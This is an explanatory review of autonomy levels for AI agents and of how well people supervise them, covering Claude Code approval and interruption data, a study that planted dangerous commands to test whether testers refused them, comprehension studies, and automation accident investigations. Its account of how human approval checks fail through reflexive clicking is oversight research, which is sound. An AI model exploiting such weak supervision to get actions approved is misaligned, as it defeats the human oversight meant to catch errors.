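Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by what the user does. They illustrate each level with the same agent model, tools and computer, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

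| Level | User's role | What happens in the example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches and bits of code | Control everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent summarises reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
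| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data and the report's format, then asks for passwords and a final go-ahead | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | Read the log, or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. This distinction is useful because people tend to treat higher levels as progress. But Feng and colleagues propose assigning levels by finding the least help an agent needs to reach a given score. That test partly measures capability, because a more capable agent needs less help.

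In this scheme, the user is an "approver" at level 4, where the agent contacts them only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Someone who approves every command in Claude Code's manual mode is therefore not an approver in this sense. At level 4, the user consents to a few actions and the agent reports all the others.

*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on four kinds of authority that a person or an AI can hold. It matches each level to a range on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which makes its levels easier to compare with older research than Feng's roles are, though Feng's roles describe the user's job more fully.

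Role names can also mislead, because different schemes use the same name for different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng's scheme, the user is the consultant and the agent leads the work.

Feng's roles, like the SAE levels for cars, describe the job that designers intended people to do. An approver who accepts every request without reading it has no more influence than an observer. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem.

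### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed records of real use, covering Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

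Anthropic thinks users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but other explanations could account for some of the change. Users in manual mode can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some users may just have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred. Users who reached 750 sessions may also always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

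The reasons users interrupt are more informative than how often they do it. Claude itself classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, so they were probably following the work. In another 17%, they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, which takes much less understanding. In 7%, they had enough help to continue alone.

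The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like a car's takeover requests, these questions work only when the system detects that it needs help.

In later figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, where users don't approve individual actions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, so many new users no longer start by approving each action. It is unknown whether they will learn to interrupt as often as earlier users did.

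### Why a click is weak evidence of awareness

Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, but the approval rate alone is not enough to establish that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests, close to the 100% approved by a user who reads nothing. Both rates are higher than 97%, presumably because people also refuse harmless commands that they don't want.

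To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers have to plant a request that those people ought to refuse. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

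Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the vigilance argument, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result in support of replacing manual approval. Even so, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them.

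Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain that judging an agent's request properly is harder than it looks because the user has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and foresee what the action might cause. The screen may show little of this, and each request interrupts the user's work.

In a survey of developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show whether heavy demands lead developers to approve code without understanding it, or whether developers who understand less find supervision more demanding.

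Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests for approval. A plan is easier than a single request to compare with what the user wanted, and a rejection may reflect a change of mind as well as careful reading. A good plan can still be carried out badly, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who sees only the plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command.

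Another option is to ask the user for more than approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes two kinds of check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user confirms a proposed action, and in the other, the user can change the action's settings or add information before it goes ahead. The second check is harder to do without thinking, at least when the user has something to add.

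### When fewer approvals make sense

When work is easy to undo, it can be sensible to approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. A driver who notices a mistake two seconds late may already have crashed, but a programmer can often restore an earlier version of the code. Programmers can also run tests on the finished work, which may reveal more than reading each command as it appears.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. An agent that asked permission only for such actions would ask about 8 times per 1,000 actions, so users could give each request more thought. But the agent, or a program checking it, would have to recognise which actions are irreversible.

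Many developers seem to want something similar. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports that in 59% of answers about giving agents more autonomy, developers asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its work, or a way to undo it.

This way of supervising still depends on the user noticing trouble. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Most will instead check the agent's output afterwards, which works only if they understand it.

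### Whether people understand what AI did for them

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(Im)Paired Programming* with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some were randomly assigned an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

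Students with the agent produced more accurate games in less time than the chatbot group. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed, while seeing only short extracts of it. They scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot group, a large difference. When they later extended their games without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and worse after adjusting for the better code they had started with.

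These questions resemble a freeze probe, except that the students answered them after the task rather than during it. Because the students were randomly assigned to tools, the result is good evidence that letting an agent write the code reduces understanding of it.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured something closer to failure performance in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Thirty-five students, academics and developers wrote one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, without knowing that a second part would follow. The researchers then planted errors in both programs. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. These differences are smaller, perhaps because each task involved only one short program that people could quickly reread.

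Using AI can also keep people from learning the skills they need to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could have been due to chance.

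Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. Two others who had it write the code but then asked questions about it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious.

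Some studies have found no harm. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person study in which AI made no major difference to comprehension. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a larger experiment, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts. People who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant.

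### The missing comparison of approval levels

No published study appears to have used a direct measure of situation awareness to compare approval levels. Balepur and colleagues found that students who automatically accepted the agent's edits understood their code less well, but the students chose how to review the edits, so weaker or less interested students may have been more likely to accept them automatically.

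*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to this question. It tested when an agent should ask for confirmation. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. They checked its work either at several points during the task or only at the end.

A mathematical model determined when the checks took place. For each possible schedule, it added the time needed for the checks to the expected time for finding a mistake, correcting it and redoing the later steps, then selected the schedule with the lowest total. In the image task, each of the 12 steps had a 91% chance of being right, so the agent would finish without a mistake only about 32% of the time (0.91¹²).

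Checking during the task reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. The checks shortened the task by about 29% when the mistake happened early and 2% when it happened in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the mistake happened late.

This is a good argument for a few well-placed checks, at least with an unreliable agent. Six of the seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had good reason to look for one. If each step in the image task were 99% reliable, the agent would finish without a mistake 89% of the time. The model would then tend to place fewer checks, and people might do them less carefully. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preferences, so their results cannot show whether the checks made people more aware of what the agent was doing.

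Researchers could test that by randomly assigning programmers to manual, plan or auto mode on the same long task. They could pause the work to ask them what the agent had changed and what it would do next, then plant a single mistake and see who caught it.

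## What accident investigations show

Accident investigators examine the rare, dangerous failures that experimenters can only imitate. They can often reconstruct what the operators saw and did from recorders, cameras and interviews. In the four cases below, automation was flying an airliner, driving a customer's car, driving a test car with a paid supervisor, and identifying targets for a missile battery.

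### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed.

The official account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. According to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the blockage probably caused the airspeed readings to disagree. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. In this mode, the computers no longer prevent pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls, which means that its wings no longer produce enough lift.

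The co-pilots therefore got more control over the aircraft just as their instruments became unreliable. They had no advance notice, but an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, and one of them took over within seconds. That pilot then repeatedly pulled the nose up.

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that chief investigator Alain Bouillard said the co-pilots never understood they were in a stall. The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people aboard (AeroSafety World, 2012).

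The co-pilots noticed the automation failure at once but misunderstood the situation it left them in. The investigators blamed their control inputs, but also found that neither had called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. Neither had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so their skills had not simply decayed through disuse. A lower level of automation would have given them practice only if it had required them to fly by hand during the cruise. Flying by hand would not have prevented the loss of airspeed readings.

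### Two crashes with Ford BlueCruise

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the BlueCruise partial automation system in hands-free mode.

One night in February 2024, a Ford driver on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, was following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane. Street lights lit the road, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds before the Ford hit it at almost 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered away.

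The car's monitoring camera triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact because the driver was looking away. In the last five seconds, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each glance he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system gave an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road could restart the count, so it classified him as attentive until the crash.

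The NTSB concluded that the driver understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. But Ford had designed its cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford meant this to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. The driver may well have known that he had to watch the road without knowing that the car would not slow down for a stationary vehicle.

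The second crash happened the following month in Philadelphia. A driver impaired by alcohol was going about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit one of two stopped cars, and two people died. She could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds at most, and another car may have blocked her view for part of that time.

The camera recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds. Investigators tested another Mach-E and found that the system counted looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel as looking at the road. They thought she had probably been using a phone. The NTSB ruled out unfamiliarity with the system, although it had no information about how well she knew it.

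In both cases, the investigators blamed distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and in the Philadelphia crash they also blamed alcohol. They criticised the design of the car too, and their recommendations included federal guidelines for keeping drivers engaged "by design". BlueCruise already lets drivers steer a little without switching it off, but neither driver was doing so just before their crashes, so offering shared control evidently does not ensure that drivers use it.

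The NTSB had blamed overreliance in all its earlier investigations of crashes under partial automation, which involved Teslas. Before the first fatal crash, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds. At Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone.

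### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber was testing a car in Tempe, Arizona, that did all the driving on routes it had mapped in advance. A trained employee sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. On March 18, 2018, the car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timing:

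| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving normally | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back from braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Still moving at about 39 mph | Starts to steer |

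The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also ruled out automatic emergency braking when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and left the braking to the operator in those cases.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction for the previous 19 minutes.

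The operator had completed the route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Experience like this makes watching the road seem unnecessary. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a prompt, at least in an easier situation, but just before the crash she was not watching for a problem that the car had failed to recognise.

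The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had removed the second employee from each car and seldom checked recordings of the remaining operators.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automation was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. This extra automatic function might have saved the pedestrian without making the operator any more aware.

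### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American air defence system that classifies approaching aircraft and missiles and can fire at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes correspond to the consent and veto levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In March, a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile aimed at its radar. According to a 2004 summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado did not respond to an electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

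The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which limited their view of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. The inquiry blamed the classification rules, the training and the identification procedures, among other things.

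In April, a battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, according to a 2018 account by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. The battery was in automatic mode and fired, killing the pilot.

A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic, and recommended giving operators more awareness and control. But control alone may not be enough. Although the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority not to fire, they had about a minute to judge the software's classification, using mostly the software's own information. More time or an independent source of information would probably have helped them more than another approval step.

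### Twenty-six aviation cases

Larger collections of accidents can show whether the same problems recur. Gawron lists 26 aviation accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013, not including Air France 447. In 2024, Endsley sorted them into three types of problem:

| Problem | Endsley's figure | Number of cases out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of awareness while out of the loop | 58% | 15 |
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 27% | 7 |
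| Difficulty directing the automation | 36% | 9 would be 35%, 10 would be 38% |

The last percentage must be slightly wrong, because no whole number of cases gives 36%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some accidents involved several problems. Endsley did not publish how each case was classified, so readers cannot check the other figures.

The 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami is a clear example of lost awareness. The crew were preoccupied with an apparent landing gear fault when light pressure on the control wheel switched off the automation holding their altitude, and they did not hear the altitude alert.

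Three of the cases show that one confusing control can repeatedly cause the same mistake. On the Airbus A320, pilots could set a descent as an angle or a speed in feet per minute. At Gatwick in 1988, a crew who meant to descend at three degrees had the aircraft in the wrong mode and almost landed three miles short of the runway. At San Diego in 1990, a pilot set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, but the crew caught the error. At Strasbourg in 1992, a crew apparently selected 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees and crashed. A clearer display could have helped all three crews without any change in the level of automation.

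Most of the 26 cases on the list come from a 1996 review by the FAA, and 24 date from before 1997. They were chosen as examples of problems on the flight deck, so Endsley's 58% is a share of those examples and doesn't estimate the proportion of all accidents that involve lost awareness. Some of the cases are only loosely connected with automation. The description of a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago, for instance, mentions only that the pilot was late in using reverse thrust.

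### Why accidents cannot rank the levels

These cases show that the out-of-the-loop problem occurs in real work as well as in laboratory studies with students. Licensed pilots and trained test drivers have lost track of what was happening, sometimes with fatal results. Accident reports can also reveal hazards that nobody had thought to test, such as a camera that mistakes a driver looking at a phone for one watching the road.

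To calculate a failure rate for each level of automation, researchers would also need to know how much operators use it. The Defense Science Board's task force estimated that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even a tiny error rate could have produced a few shootdowns. Comparing semi-automatic and automatic mode would require such figures for each mode, along with the number of mistakes that crews prevented.

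For cars, even the number of crashes is uncertain, because a carmaker that detects more of its crashes will seem to have more of them. NTSB found that about 85% of the reports on partial automation filed under US rules between July 2021 and December 2025 came from Tesla. Most of Tesla's reports were based on data that its cars transmitted automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB called.

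Recoveries are even harder to count. The crew recovered in at least six of Gawron's cases, but most recoveries never appear in such a list. The Uber operator's quick takeover would probably have attracted no attention if she had not crashed 19 minutes later.

An accident also cannot show what would have happened at another level of automation. In San Antonio, a driver whose car had no cruise control changed lanes and avoided the stopped Honda shortly before the Ford hit it. This fits the argument that manual drivers stay more aware, but it is only one driver. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead of the Ford also swerved around the stopped cars, but then lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford driver there was impaired and speeding, and might have crashed without automation too.

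### Hindsight

Investigators know the outcome, so they can easily overestimate how obvious the danger was. The driver in San Antonio had little reason to expect a stationary car on a nearly empty highway. The NTSB cites a 2022 experiment in which people watched brief clips of driving. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, participants missed 57% of the hazards.

In some of its earlier Tesla investigations, the NTSB inferred that drivers were disengaged because they had not responded to an obvious hazard. That inference is circular in the same way as some measures of complacency. The evidence from San Antonio and Tempe is stronger because cameras recorded where the operators were looking before each crash. But a camera cannot show why someone looked away, so "overreliance" is still an interpretation.

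Skraaning and Jamieson reject "linear chains of failure events" that claim to give the one correct explanation of an accident. They classify the Miami crash as an accidental deactivation by the crew, but it also fits Endsley's description of lost awareness. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests making the automation harder to switch off by accident, while the second suggests helping the crew notice that it has switched off.

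### Accidents and the Halden results

In the Halden study, experienced nuclear crews handled a fault about equally well at every degree of automation. Endsley responds that accidents like these show that experience and a complex workplace do not protect people from the out-of-the-loop problem. The accidents do refute the idea that experienced people in complex workplaces are immune. But the Halden study tested whether more automation made crews perform worse, and accidents cannot settle that without a comparison between degrees of automation.

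Endsley also argues that the trade-off between routine and failure performance is probabilistic, so a few studies that find no effect do not disprove it. This is reasonable, but a collection of accidents cannot establish a probability either.

Skraaning and Jamieson also started from aviation accidents when they called for experiments to include a wider range of failures, which Endsley and several other researchers support. Researchers could base a scenario on an accident such as the one at Tempe, with automation that detects an obstacle, misclassifies it and gives no warning until the last moment. They could repeat the scenario in a simulator, with some people steering and others only watching.
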